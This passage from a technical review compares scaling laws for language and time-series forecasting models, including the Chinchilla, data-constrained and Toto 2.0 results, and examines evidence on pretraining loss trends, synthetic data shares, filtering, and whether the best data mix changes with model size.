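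Substituting $D = C/6N$ and solving for $N$ shows that the best model size grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, a result that *Effective Frontiers* (2026) also derives. With the Chinchilla exponents, this is $C^{0.45}$, and the number of tokens grows as $C^{0.55}$. With ten times the compute, the best model should be about 2.8 times as large and trained on about 3.5 times as many tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended increasing model size much faster than training data as compute grows. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they found that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the number of training tokens as $C^{0.27}$, where $C$ is training compute. With ten times the compute, the model would be 5.4 times as large but trained on only 1.9 times as many tokens. Developers who followed this advice built models like Gopher.

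Researchers who later reproduced the 2020 result traced the disagreement to three details. Kaplan's team had left the model's last layer out of the compute count, used an unsuitable warm-up (the opening phase of training, when the learning rate rises to its full value), and not tuned the optimiser separately for each scale. Correcting all three brought the old result into close agreement with Chinchilla. A few training settings had changed the field's advice on model size, which is a good reason to check the tuning whenever someone reports how performance changes with size.

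Even the Chinchilla law does not determine the best model size precisely. For the compute used to train Chinchilla, the coefficients above give an optimum of about 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, or more than 90 tokens per parameter. The familiar figure of 20 tokens per parameter comes from other fits by the same team. The choice matters little, since the predicted loss is 1.930 for the smaller model and 1.937 for Chinchilla.

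These laws assume that all the models in a fit train on the same mixture of text. $D$ counts tokens regardless of their content, and a developer who changes the mixture would have to fit $E$, $A$ and $B$ again. The laws also predict loss, and a model's loss on text like its training text can improve without an equal improvement on a new task. They support the claim that increasing size reliably helps when the mixture stays the same, but they can't show whether size or composition matters more.

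### When the corpus can't grow

The Chinchilla law also assumes that every token is new. Because compute is growing much faster than the supply of text, several groups have tried to relax that assumption, including Lovelace and colleagues (2026) in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. A developer with a fixed corpus can use extra compute only to train a larger model or to make more passes, called epochs, through the same text.

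Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that repeating data helps, with diminishing returns, and modified the Chinchilla law so that a token's value decays with repetition. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) similarly uses a function to convert each reused token into an equivalent amount of fresh text, and distinguishes cases where compute, data or model size limits the loss.

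Researchers disagree about what happens to the best model size. Under the formula in *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), it levels off at a finite value as compute grows, because beyond that point extra parameters cost more through overfitting than they gain. Overfitting means learning accidental details of the training text that don't carry over to new text. Ethan Baron and colleagues at Q Labs, a research company, reached the opposite conclusion in October 2026: on a fixed corpus, the best size keeps growing with compute. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, describe their formula:

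$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(UR)^{\beta}} + P(R-1)^{\delta}(N/U^{\gamma})^{\kappa} - \frac{F\,(1-1/M)^{\mu}}{N^{\nu}U^{\epsilon}R^{\rho}}$$

$U$ is the number of distinct tokens, $R$ the number of epochs and $M$ the number of models whose predictions the developer averages. The other letters are constants the team fitted to its runs.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $E$ | Loss that no amount of data or parameters removes |
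| $A/N^{\alpha}$ | Extra loss from too few parameters |
| $B/(UR)^{\beta}$ | Extra loss from processing too few tokens, counting repeats |
| $P(R-1)^{\delta}(N/U^{\gamma})^{\kappa}$ | Overfitting, which is zero after one epoch and grows with further epochs and with the size of the model relative to the corpus |
| $F$ term | Gain from averaging several models, which is zero for one model and approaches a ceiling as more are added |

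With one epoch and one model, the last two terms vanish, leaving the Chinchilla law. The overfitting term counted against large models in earlier laws, which, according to Vegesna and colleagues, kept the weight decay the same at every scale. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step, which makes the model less likely to memorise its corpus. Baron's team found the best weight decay separately for each combination of model size, corpus size and epochs, and the best value rose steeply with both model size and epochs. With enough weight decay, a larger model trained for more epochs keeps improving.

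The team tested its rule for setting weight decay and learning rate at 16 times the compute of the runs used to fit it. The loss was within 0.01 of the best achievable on every axis the team tried. This is good evidence for the rule, although 0.01 is more than half the reduction in loss that doubling Chinchilla's parameters would bring.

The figures in the paper's title go much further. For a corpus of 5 trillion tokens and $10^{29}$ operations, the law recommends about 7,000 times as many parameters as Chinchilla's 250 billion. That number is an extrapolation, and one of the team's published fits used a corpus of 50 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of the size. It is also a total over all the averaged models, so it doesn't describe one network. The compute budget is far more than current models use. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's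 chief science officer, puts most of the company's models released in 2026 below $10^{26}$ operations.

### Toto 2.0

For a long time, forecasting had no comparable regularity. In *Toto 2.0*, Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) observe that in competing model families a larger version sometimes forecasts worse than a smaller one. Their own family, from the software-monitoring company Datadog, has five models with 4 million, 22 million, 313 million, 1 billion and 2.5 billion parameters. The team trained all five with the same recipe, and each increase in size improved the forecasts.

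The models are patch Transformers like the one Wen and colleagues trained, but with patches of 32 values instead of 16. Some layers use earlier values from a single series, and others compare related series at the same time step, such as one server's processor load and memory use. Training hides up to 16 consecutive patches, or 512 values, and the model predicts nine quantiles, from 10 to 90 per cent.

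Quantile training also led the team to change the optimiser. When a forecast of the 90 per cent quantile is too low, the gradient used to correct it is the same size whether the forecast was off by 1 or by 1,000. Khwaja and colleagues suggest that AdamW, the usual optimiser, works poorly here because it relies on variation in gradients to choose its step sizes. They replaced it with NorMuon, which rescales the updates so that a few neurons don't dominate.

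For real data, the team used only Datadog's own monitoring records, such as processor use, request latency and error rates, which made up 42.5 per cent of the training mix. A search on a small model had favoured leaving out public forecasting datasets. The remaining 57.5 per cent of the mix was synthetic, from a generator that produces shifting trends, sudden changes and long-range dependence. The team also used a larger share of slowly sampled records than in the previous version, Toto 1.0. Records taken every ten seconds fell from 78.5 to 47.1 per cent of the real data, while those taken every five minutes or less often rose from 5 to 35 per cent.

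Toto 2.0 ranked first on BOOM, GIFT-Eval and TIME. BOOM is Datadog's own collection of monitoring metrics, so it resembles the models' real training data. GIFT-Eval and TIME cover sales, energy, health and other subjects absent from that data, so ranking first on them is much stronger evidence of zero-shot ability than a good score from a model trained on public datasets. The evidence is somewhat weakened because the team chose its settings by scores on GIFT-Eval's validation set, but no model trained on that set, and the team didn't use TIME to choose settings.

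Performance improves steadily with size, but one of the four steps up in size also involves more data. The three larger models processed 5.04 trillion data points and the two smaller ones 3.40 trillion, in the same proportions of real and synthetic data. The step from 22 million to 313 million parameters therefore combines a 14-fold increase in size with 48 per cent more data. In the other three steps, the 22-million model beats the 4-million model, the 1-billion model beats the 313-million model, and the 2.5-billion model beats the 1-billion model, each on the same amount of data as the model it beats, so size must account for those gains.

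Toto 2.0 also provides evidence that a model's design and training matter. Its 22-million-parameter model matches Toto 1.0 with a seventh of the parameters. The team changed the architecture, optimiser and data together, so how much each contributed is unknown.

### Tuning a small model for a large one

Khwaja and colleagues attribute the uneven record of earlier model families to how training settings change with size. The most important setting is the learning rate, which determines how far the optimiser moves the weights at each step. In a wider network, each neuron adds up more inputs. AdamW moves every weight by roughly the same amount, so quadrupling the width can make each step change a neuron's output about four times as much. A learning rate that suits a narrow model can therefore make a wide one unstable, and the best value can shift tenfold over a range of widths. A team that tunes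 its small model and reuses the settings will train its large model poorly, and the large model may then do worse than the small one.

Tuning each size separately would solve this but cost too much, since every full-sized run takes days. The Datadog team used a method called u-μP instead. It combines two ideas:

- Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, rescales the initial weights and the learning rate of each layer according to its width, so that one training step changes the network's internal values by a similar amount at any width.
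- Unit scaling adds fixed multipliers so that weights, internal values and gradients all start out at a similar size, which makes the rescaling simpler to apply.

With these corrections, the best learning rate for a narrow model is also close to the best for a wide one. The team could then search for settings on a proxy model with 10 million parameters, 12 layers and a width of 256. It chose that width because earlier work had found that the best settings drift in narrower models. Each trial ran for 30,000 steps and took a few hours. There were 17 continuous settings and several categorical ones, about $10^{19}$ combinations even on a coarse grid, so the team split the search into four rounds. It settled the architecture and data first, then the optimiser, then the schedule for lowering the learning rate, and carried the best result of each round into the next. The team used the winning configuration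 for all five models, changing only the width, depth and number of attention heads.

This explanation fits the 2020 language result, where tuning also distorted the relation between size and error. But Khwaja and colleagues didn't retrain a rival family with their method, so the uneven results in other families could partly have other causes, such as too little data for the larger models. Vegesna and colleagues also warn that the method, μP, covers the learning rate but not weight decay, whose best value rises with model size when data repeats. If the same is true in forecasting, the largest Toto models may be slightly undertuned, and their lead over the small ones would understate the benefit of size.

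### A scaling law for forecasting

Khwaja and colleagues plot the models' ranks against their size, but ranks don't show how much better one model is than another. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a way to estimate the differences in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*. They ran 21 released models, including the five Toto models, on 23 GIFT-Eval tasks from six domains, varying the length of the history and the forecast. They averaged the 18,768 results over tasks into 1,070 points.

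They derived their formula from three observations about the logarithm of the normalised MASE, which they write as $R$:

1. A larger model does better, and its advantage grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length $L$.
2. A longer input helps, but less and less as it grows.
3. A longer forecast horizon $H$ raises the error by the same percentage for every model and input length.

Writing each observation as a slope and integrating gives a law with five fitted parameters:

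$$\log R = c + \alpha\log H - (\gamma + \beta\log N)\log L + q(\log L)^2$$

$N$ is the number of active parameters in millions. Size enters only through the product of $\beta$, $\log N$ and $\log L$, so its effect depends on input length. A separate term in $\log N$ would give a large model the same advantage at every input length. Dai and colleagues compared formulas with more parameters and preferred the simpler form when the extra parameters improved accuracy only slightly. The fitted values are $c = 0.966$, $\alpha = 0.0429$, $\gamma = 0.362$, $\beta = 0.00185$ and $q = 0.0222$.

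The table gives approximate normalised MASE for the five Toto sizes on a 192-step forecast, calculated from the formula rather than measured.

| Parameters | Data points in training | Input of 2,048 steps | Input of 4,096 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 3.40 trillion | 0.742 | 0.737 |
| 22 million | 3.40 trillion | 0.725 | 0.718 |
| 313 million | 5.04 trillion | 0.698 | 0.689 |
| 1 billion | 5.04 trillion | 0.687 | 0.677 |
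| 2.5 billion | 5.04 trillion | 0.678 | 0.668 |

A 625-fold increase in parameters lowers the error by about 9 per cent with 2,048 steps of history, or about 1 per cent per doubling. Wen and colleagues got roughly the same improvement in MASE by adding synthetic and mixed series to their real ones, without adding parameters. The gain from size may be small partly because much of the error in a forecast is noise that no model could predict. The law has no term for irreducible error like Chinchilla's $E$, so its percentages refer to the whole error.

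The advantage of size grows with input length. Over the same range of sizes, the law gives an 8 per cent reduction with 1,024 steps of history and 10 per cent with 8,192. The input length at which more history stops helping also rises with size, from about 3,700 steps for the smallest Toto model to about 4,800 for the largest. All the tasks used to fit the law have more than 1,000 past observations, so it is untested on shorter series, such as eighteen months of daily sales.

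Dai and colleagues explain the link between size and history with a simplified model of forecasting. Suppose that several separate rules govern a series, such as a weekly cycle and a response to holidays, and that a forecaster can learn only the first $r$ of $p$ rules. The variance of its error is then

$$V_r(L) = \sigma^2 + \sum_{j\le r}\frac{s_j}{1+k_jL} + \sum_{j>r}s_j$$

where $\sigma^2$ is pure noise, $s_j$ is the variation due to rule $j$, and $k_j$ measures how quickly history reveals that rule. (Dai and colleagues write $s_j$ and $k_j$ as products of more basic quantities.) History shrinks the first sum and leaves the second alone. If a rule has $s = 0.1$ and $k = 0.01$, learning it removes 0.05 of the variance after 100 observations and 0.091 after 1,000. An additional rule is thus worth more to a forecaster with a longer record. The link to real networks depends on the assumption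 that more parameters let a model use more rules, which the equation doesn't test.

To check the law, the team refitted it on the 16 models outside the Toto family and predicted the results of the five Toto models. The average error on single points was 11.53 per cent, larger than the difference between the smallest and largest Toto models. After averaging over five forecast lengths, the error fell to 1.09 per cent for inputs of 2,048 steps and 1.50 per cent for 4,096. A flat line through the middle of the family would miss by about 3 per cent, going by the values in the table, so the law captures the trend with size. It predicts the average benefit of a larger model well, but is a poor guide to the result on any particular forecasting problem.

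The law has no term for pretraining data. The 21 models came from developers who used different corpora, and a developer with the resources to train a large model can often obtain a large corpus as well. Some of the effect attributed to parameters may therefore come from the data. The Toto family reduces this concern, because the trend continues within pairs of Toto models trained on the same amount of data, but it can't remove the concern for the other 16 models.

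### Whether pretraining gains continue

In November 2026, OpenAI published unusually direct evidence on whether the returns to model size must soon run out, as critics of the size view often argue. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining loss of its successive base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that AI companies should use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress for safety standards.

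OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out sample of its own source code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the correct next token.

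The improvement has sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the published values for 13 models and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that the gains in between came mostly from later stages of training. The published values are hard to reconcile with a claim that pretraining no longer improves models.

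OpenAI's chart is much less useful for deciding whether size was responsible, because it plots loss against date and omits each model's parameter count, compute and corpus contents. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute together. If so, larger runs and better methods both contributed, and the chart doesn't show how much each did.

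The held-out set consists of code, so a corpus with a larger share of code could also lower the loss without any increase in model size. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains.

The slow stretch from 2023 to 2025 may also be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the published values don't correct for this. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 24. Its loss per token would be 0.8 if the old tokeniser split the passage into 30 tokens, and 0.96 if the new one split it into 25, so an equally good model would look worse. The tokeniser change could therefore hide some earlier progress, but it wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenisers again. OpenAI also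 acknowledges that its held-out set is small.

Anthropic responded in December with its own loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan, who published it, considers loss a good predictor of how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also writes that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in what models can do, although compute may still be the most important resource for research. His 2020 paper helped persuade the field to build larger models.

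## The view that the best data mix depends on model size

A third view is that the value of a corpus depends on the size of the model trained on it. The Chinchilla law, which applies to one mixture of text at a time, does not rule this out. Neither does the recipe-and-corpus experiment, which found that recipe and corpus make mostly separate contributions to the score. If this view is right, data and size cannot be ranked by importance without specifying a model and a training budget.

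In its weak form, this view holds that better data helps at every model size but by different amounts, so its compute-equivalent gain changes with scale. In its strong form, the ranking of the corpora changes with model size, so a developer who picks the best mix on a small model picks the wrong one for a large model. The BeyondWeb scores show neither effect, but they come from only two model sizes, which are close together.

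### Rewritten web pages and synthetic textbooks

For synthetic text, the most direct test comes from Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. The team, mostly at Meta, trained over 1,000 language models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on 1 to 200 billion tokens. Its real data was unfiltered text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. An open model with 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B-Instruct, produced the synthetic data in three forms:

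- Encyclopedia style: the generator rewrites a web page as a well-structured article. A shop's page for a Porsche 911 intercooler became a short article about the part.
- Question and answer: the generator turns the same page into a list of questions with answers.
- Textbooks: the generator drafts an outline for a ten-chapter book from a web page, then writes each chapter from the outline alone. One book covered the Baltimore Orioles' spring training.

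The first two count as rephrased text because their content still comes from pages written by people. Kang and colleagues scored every model by its average loss on 14 English text collections from The Pile and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. The table compares each mix with web text alone for models with 1 billion parameters.

| Synthetic text | 100% synthetic | 67% synthetic | 33% synthetic |
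|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia style | No clear gain | Lower loss | Lower loss, similar to 67% |
| Question and answer | No clear gain | Lower loss | Lower loss, similar to 67% |
| Textbooks | Clearly higher loss | Higher loss | Lower loss above about 20 billion tokens |

At large budgets, a model trained on one third rephrased text needed 5 to 10 times fewer tokens to reach the same loss as a model trained on web text alone. This somewhat overstates the compute-equivalent gain, because model size was fixed at 1 billion parameters, whereas a developer with ten times the compute would also enlarge the model and so get more from web text alone.

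Kang and colleagues held the budget at 50 billion tokens and varied the number of parameters. As the model grew, a 67 per cent share of rephrased text became marginally worse than 33 per cent, although it had become marginally better when the budget grew. The advantage of the 33 per cent textbook mix over plain web text also shrank in larger models. They conclude that a high synthetic share works less well with large models than with large budgets.

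Part of this conclusion rests on extrapolation. Curves fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the loss at 3 billion with an average error of only 0.30 per cent, but the team extended them to 400 billion. A model that size trained on 50 billion tokens would have eight parameters per token, and no developer would train one. Differences that are marginal at 3 billion parameters could easily change sign at 400 billion.

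To search the mixing ratio more finely, the team trained about 400 more models at ten shares of synthetic data, from 0 to 100 per cent. The models had 200 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on 1 to 50 billion tokens.

| Synthetic text | Best share, smaller models and budgets | Best share, larger models and budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia style | About 30% | About 30% |
| Question and answer | About 50% | About 30% |
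| Textbooks | Under 5% | Higher, but mostly below the rephrased shares |

The best shares for rephrased text thus converge near 30 per cent, though that figure is approximate because the search tested no shares between 20 and 50 per cent. For encyclopedia-style text the best share didn't change, which counts against the view that the mix depends on size. For the other two kinds it moved in opposite directions, so a single rule such as "larger models need less synthetic data" doesn't fit even this one study. The models in the search also differed only fivefold in size, while the budgets differed fiftyfold, so most of the movement could come from the budget.

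Two features of the design limit how widely the 30 per cent figure applies. The baseline is unfiltered web text, and rewriting messy pages achieves some of what filtering would, so the gain over a well-filtered corpus is probably smaller. The team also measured loss rather than performance on tasks. It did test whether a larger generator would improve the synthetic text. An 8-billion-parameter model made better training data than a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion model did no better than the 8-billion one and was worse for encyclopedia-style text.

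### The capacity conjecture

The two researchers who ran the recipe-and-corpus experiment, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, doubt that their own result holds for large models. They compare small models to flimsy sailboats, which can carry only the most valuable cargo, and large ones to container ships. The argument has three steps, which stand or fall separately:

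1. Capacity: a small model has little room, so low-quality text displaces useful text. A large model has room to spare, and training separates the signal from the noise.
2. Repetition: a strict filter leaves so little text that a large model must go through it dozens of times, which works less well than a larger corpus of lower average quality.
3. Overtraining: developers train models on up to 100 times more tokens than the Chinchilla law recommends, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. This makes the repetition worse.

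Patel and Han tested none of the three. For the second they cite *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), whose experiments test the first two together. The Stanford team drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter, which removes documents without common English words, kept 50 per cent of the tokens. RefinedWeb, a bundle of standard cleaning rules, kept 13 per cent, and DCLM-Baseline, which adds a quality classifier, kept 2.1 per cent. The team then trained models of different sizes for different numbers of passes and compared the best loss they could reach with each corpus.

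The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse on the unfiltered sample than on the four looser filters, and more training didn't look likely to change that. From 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered sample beat all five filters after enough training, and it overtook them earlier in larger models. The ranking therefore changed with size, as the strong form of the view predicts.

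Mohri and colleagues also deliberately added two kinds of junk text, random strings of letters and real web pages with their words shuffled. Both kinds hurt the 15-million-parameter model. At 330 million parameters, most of the corpora with shuffled pages gave better results than the original sample after about 11 billion training tokens, even though up to about four fifths of the text was shuffled. The team's explanation is that a shuffled sentence about Paris being the capital of France still places "Paris" near "France".

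A simplified model shows how capacity could produce this. Suppose that a network predicts outputs through a matrix of rank $r$, which means that it can represent at most $r$ independent relationships, and that the training data mixes several tasks with inputs that don't overlap. The lowest achievable error is then

$$\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho}\sigma_j^2 + \text{noise}$$

where $\sigma_j^2$ is the weight of the $j$-th largest relationship in the data and $\rho$ is their number. Take an invented corpus with two useful tasks of weight 4 and 1 and a junk task of weight 2. A network of rank 2 learns the tasks of weight 4 and 2, and leaves the smaller useful one unlearned. Removing the junk fixes this. A network of rank 3 learns all three, so the junk costs it nothing. The result depends on the network being able to tell the tasks apart from their inputs, which false statements in ordinary prose would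 not allow. Mohri and colleagues expect such text to do harm at any size, but in a small check of Common Crawl they found pages supporting the right answer to be at least ten times as common as pages contradicting it.

The evidence that the best mix depends on model capacity is therefore good at small scale, but applying it to frontier models requires a large extrapolation. When the team enlarged the sample from 670 million to 10 billion tokens, a 1-billion-parameter model needed about ten passes instead of one before unfiltered text beat RefinedWeb, and unfiltered text never beat it for an 80-million-parameter model. If this trend held for all 240 trillion tokens of the crawl, unfiltered text would overtake filtered text near $10^{30}$ operations, about 2,000 times the $5 \times 10^{26}$ that Mohri and colleagues cite for the largest current training runs. They expect filtering to remain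 important while compute is scarce, which by their projection it is now.

Evidence on repetition is mixed. The strictest filter left Mohri and colleagues with about 14 million tokens, so their comparison is an extreme test of filtering. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found the opposite ranking in German, where a 350-million-parameter model trained repeatedly on a dense, heavily filtered corpus kept a clear lead over one that was still receiving new, randomly chosen text. A 1-billion-parameter model gained 2.08 points when its budget on the filtered corpus rose from 100 to 200 billion tokens, more than twice the smaller model's gain. The larger model benefited more from the extra passes, whereas under the conjecture it should have suffered from the lack of new text. Quality filters can raise benchmark scores without lowering loss, which may explain part of the disagreement, since the German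 study measured benchmark scores and Mohri and colleagues mainly measured loss.

Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) isolated repetition more cleanly in *Repetition Mismatch*. They mixed WikiText, about 117 million tokens, with enough web text to avoid repeating any of it, and searched for the best share of WikiText in steps of 5 percentage points. Each model processed about 3.7 billion tokens. An asterisk below marks passes and shares calculated from the other figures.

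| Parameters | Best WikiText share | Passes through WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 75%* | 24 |
| 124 million | 35% | 11* |
| 757 million | 15% | 5 |
| 1.17 billion | 15% | 5 |

The best share of WikiText fell fivefold as the models grew, even though the test set was itself made up of Wikipedia articles. Zhou and colleagues found almost the same pattern with abstracts of biomedical papers. These results come from single runs, but when the team repeated five configurations with three random seeds, the loss varied by at most 0.0085. Of all the results here, these are the clearest example of the best mix depending on model size.

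How often a developer should repeat good data depends on how much of it there is, as well as on model size. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), a study of more than 2,000 runs, finds that 15 to 20 repetitions are useful when a scarce source is mixed with plentiful text, though the best number varies with the size of the source, the compute and the model. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) also finds that the best number can change with model size.

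Nobody has tested the overtraining step directly, though arithmetic supports part of it. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 600 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Mohri and colleagues take from the developer DeepSeek, needs 60 trillion tokens. That is 16 passes through DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens, but only two through what RefinedWeb's rules would keep of the whole crawl. Overtraining is therefore a reason to loosen a very strict filter, but only a weak one to drop filtering altogether, since a moderate filter leaves enough text.

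### Evidence that data effects carry over between sizes

If rankings of corpora often changed with model size, small models would be poor guides to which corpora work best for large ones. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (*Small-to-Large Generalization*, 2025) tested this by training a 57-million-parameter model and a 760-million-parameter model on each of ten corpora. Each model trained on the number of tokens that suited its size, so the small one used 175 times less compute. (The appendix describes the small model as having 80 million parameters and using 85 times less.) Six of the corpora came from single collections, such as arXiv papers, books, Wikipedia and Markdown files. Selection algorithms, including one designed to pick the most harmful documents, produced the other four.

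The team then plotted the small model's loss against the large model's, one point per corpus, on six test sets. The two losses were highly correlated on C4 and The Pile, which are general text; on LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage; and on HellaSwag, where it picks the most plausible continuation. The correlation was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions. It weakened most when the small model had only 40 million parameters and 370 times less compute than the large model. On HellaSwag, the small models' losses tracked the large model's even when the small models answered no better than chance, because loss reflects small shifts in probability that don't change accuracy.

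This is strong evidence that a bad corpus for a small model is usually bad for a large one, but weaker evidence about choices between similar corpora. The ten corpora range from books to deliberately harmful selections, and differences that large produce a high correlation even if similarly ranked corpora change order between model sizes. A high correlation is also compatible with the weak form of the view. If a better corpus lowers the small model's loss by 0.4 and the large model's by 0.2, and every other difference halves too, the correlation is still perfect.

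The weak spots may also be systematic. Answering factual questions depends on how many facts a model can store, so capacity should matter most there. Khaddaj and colleagues don't test this explanation.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) compared corpora that resemble one another more closely, many of them variants of the same web text with different filters. The study trained 1,050 models, covering 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three random seeds. Ranking the corpora with a 150-million-parameter model correctly predicted which would do better at 1 billion parameters in about 80 per cent of the 300 pairs. Accuracy on some tasks varied between identical 1-billion-parameter runs with a standard deviation of up to 2 points, and Magnusson and colleagues say it is hard to separate that noise from real changes in ranking.

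In a smaller pilot study, *Domain2Vec* (2025) blended general web text with a knowledge-heavy corpus in steps of 20 per cent. The ranking of the blends varied greatly between test sets, but on any given test set it was nearly the same for models with 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters.

### What proxy-based mixture search assumes

Developers who tune a data mix on a proxy model, as Datadog did for Toto 2.0, assume that a mix that does relatively well on a small model with a small budget will also do relatively well on a large model with a large budget. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) calls this assumption rank preservation. It requires the order of the mixes to carry over, mainly among the best ones, but the scores themselves can differ.

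*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, September 2026) describes how Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, chose the data mix for a large training run. The team started with 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens, then removed duplicates and text that contained benchmark answers. It sorted the remaining documents into 40 topics and five quality bands, which gives 200 buckets. A mix is a list of 200 weights that set how often training samples from each bucket. The team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixes, scored them on benchmarks, and fitted a regression that predicts the score from the mix. It then used the regression to choose the mix for the large run.

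A thousand runs, though a lot of training, provide little data for this problem. A regression with one coefficient per bucket has about five runs for each coefficient. A term for every pair of buckets, to capture cases where two kinds of text help each other, would add 19,900 coefficients. The search therefore relies on the relation between weights and scores being fairly simple and holding at the target size.

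*Olmix* (2026) compared small proxy models with 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same data mixes. Proxies with at least 15 million parameters ranked the mixes much as the large models did, with a rank correlation of about 0.89 (1 would be an identical order). For proxies with 1 million parameters, the correlation was 0.73. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that tiny proxies become inaccurate when a developer optimises for mathematics and code together, because they train too little to learn either.

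Zhou and colleagues identified a different failure, which arises even when the proxy has as many parameters as the target. A run with a sixteenth of the tokens repeats a scarce source a sixteenth as often, so the source looks more valuable than it will be in the full run. For their 1.17-billion-parameter model, the short run led to a WikiText share that was 85 percentage points too high. When they also cut both corpora to a sixteenth, so that the number of repetitions matched, the error fell to 10 points. This correction failed for the 30-million-parameter model, which needed so many repetitions that the reduced corpus held too little distinct text. Marin's search could face the same problem, because Held considers some documents worth repeating many times, and a small run would hardly get through them once unless Marin's corpus were shrunk to match.

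Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, drop the assumption and put model size into the formula. They treat a model as dividing its parameters among several underlying domains, such as factual recall and reasoning, and derive

$$L(\mathbf{r}, M) = C + \sum_{i}\frac{K_i}{\eta_i(\mathbf{r})^{\alpha_i}\,M^{\beta_i}}$$

where $M$ is the number of parameters, $\mathbf{r}$ the mix, $\eta_i(\mathbf{r})$ the weight that the mix gives to domain $i$, and the other letters are fitted constants. The exponents $\beta_i$ decide whether size matters. If they are all equal, $M^{-\beta}$ factors out of the sum, and the mix with the lowest loss is the same at every size. If they differ, the domains improve at different rates as models grow, and the best mix moves.

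In the team's data, the benefit of a larger model depended on the type of text. Going from a small to a large model lowered the loss on knowledge-heavy text 4.3 times as much as going from small to medium did, compared with 2.4 times for mathematics. The fitted law therefore gives knowledge data a larger share as models grow, and mathematics and code a smaller one. The team tested it on a model with 1.2 billion active parameters (the ones used for any one token), eight times as many as the largest model used in the fit. The law's mix scored 0.532 on a weighted average of seven benchmarks, compared with 0.514 for a mix from a method that ignores size. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the two methods, since another method that does include size scored 0.526. All these runs covered only mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data, where the mix may matter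 more than it does earlier.

### What a change of ranking would look like

Suppose a small model has a loss of 3.60 after training on a filtered corpus and 3.80 after training on a broad one. Three hypothetical outcomes for a larger model show what each form of the view predicts.

| Outcome | Filtered corpus, large model | Broad corpus, large model | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant gap | 3.20 | 3.40 | Size and data add up |
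| Narrower gap | 3.20 | 3.25 | Better data is worth less at scale, but remains better |
| Reversed gap | 3.20 | 3.10 | The ranking depends on size |

Only the last row is a change of ranking, and a single reversed pair isn't enough to establish one. Each corpus's lead must exceed the noise between runs. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, as some did in DataDecide, and each corpus gets three runs per size, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1.6 points. One corpus then has to lead by more than 3 points at the small size, and the other by more than 3 points at the large size. The gap should also narrow and then reverse steadily through the sizes between, on the same test. Each size needs its own tuning, because an undertuned large model could be mistaken for one that suits a different corpus.

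The Stanford filtering experiments come closest to this standard, because unfiltered text overtakes filtered text earlier at each larger size and the team tuned weight decay and training length for each model. The shifting WikiText share is similar evidence for mixing proportions. In both cases, the shift appears where a limited corpus has to be repeated. The studies that found stable rankings mostly compared corpora large enough to avoid repetition, so the two sets of results may not conflict.

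No published forecasting experiment tests several ratios of real to synthetic data at several model sizes. Wen and colleagues changed the corpus at one model size, and Datadog chose its synthetic share using a small proxy model and kept it for all five Toto 2.0 models. Training four model sizes at five synthetic shares, three times each, would take 60 runs and would show whether the largest Toto model was trained on the right mix.

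## What synthetic data adds to real data

Kang and colleagues found different best shares for synthetic textbooks and rephrased pages, which suggests that how much synthetic data a corpus should contain depends on how that data was made. Forecasting has even more kinds of generator, and they work in quite different ways.

### Drawing a series with KernelSynth

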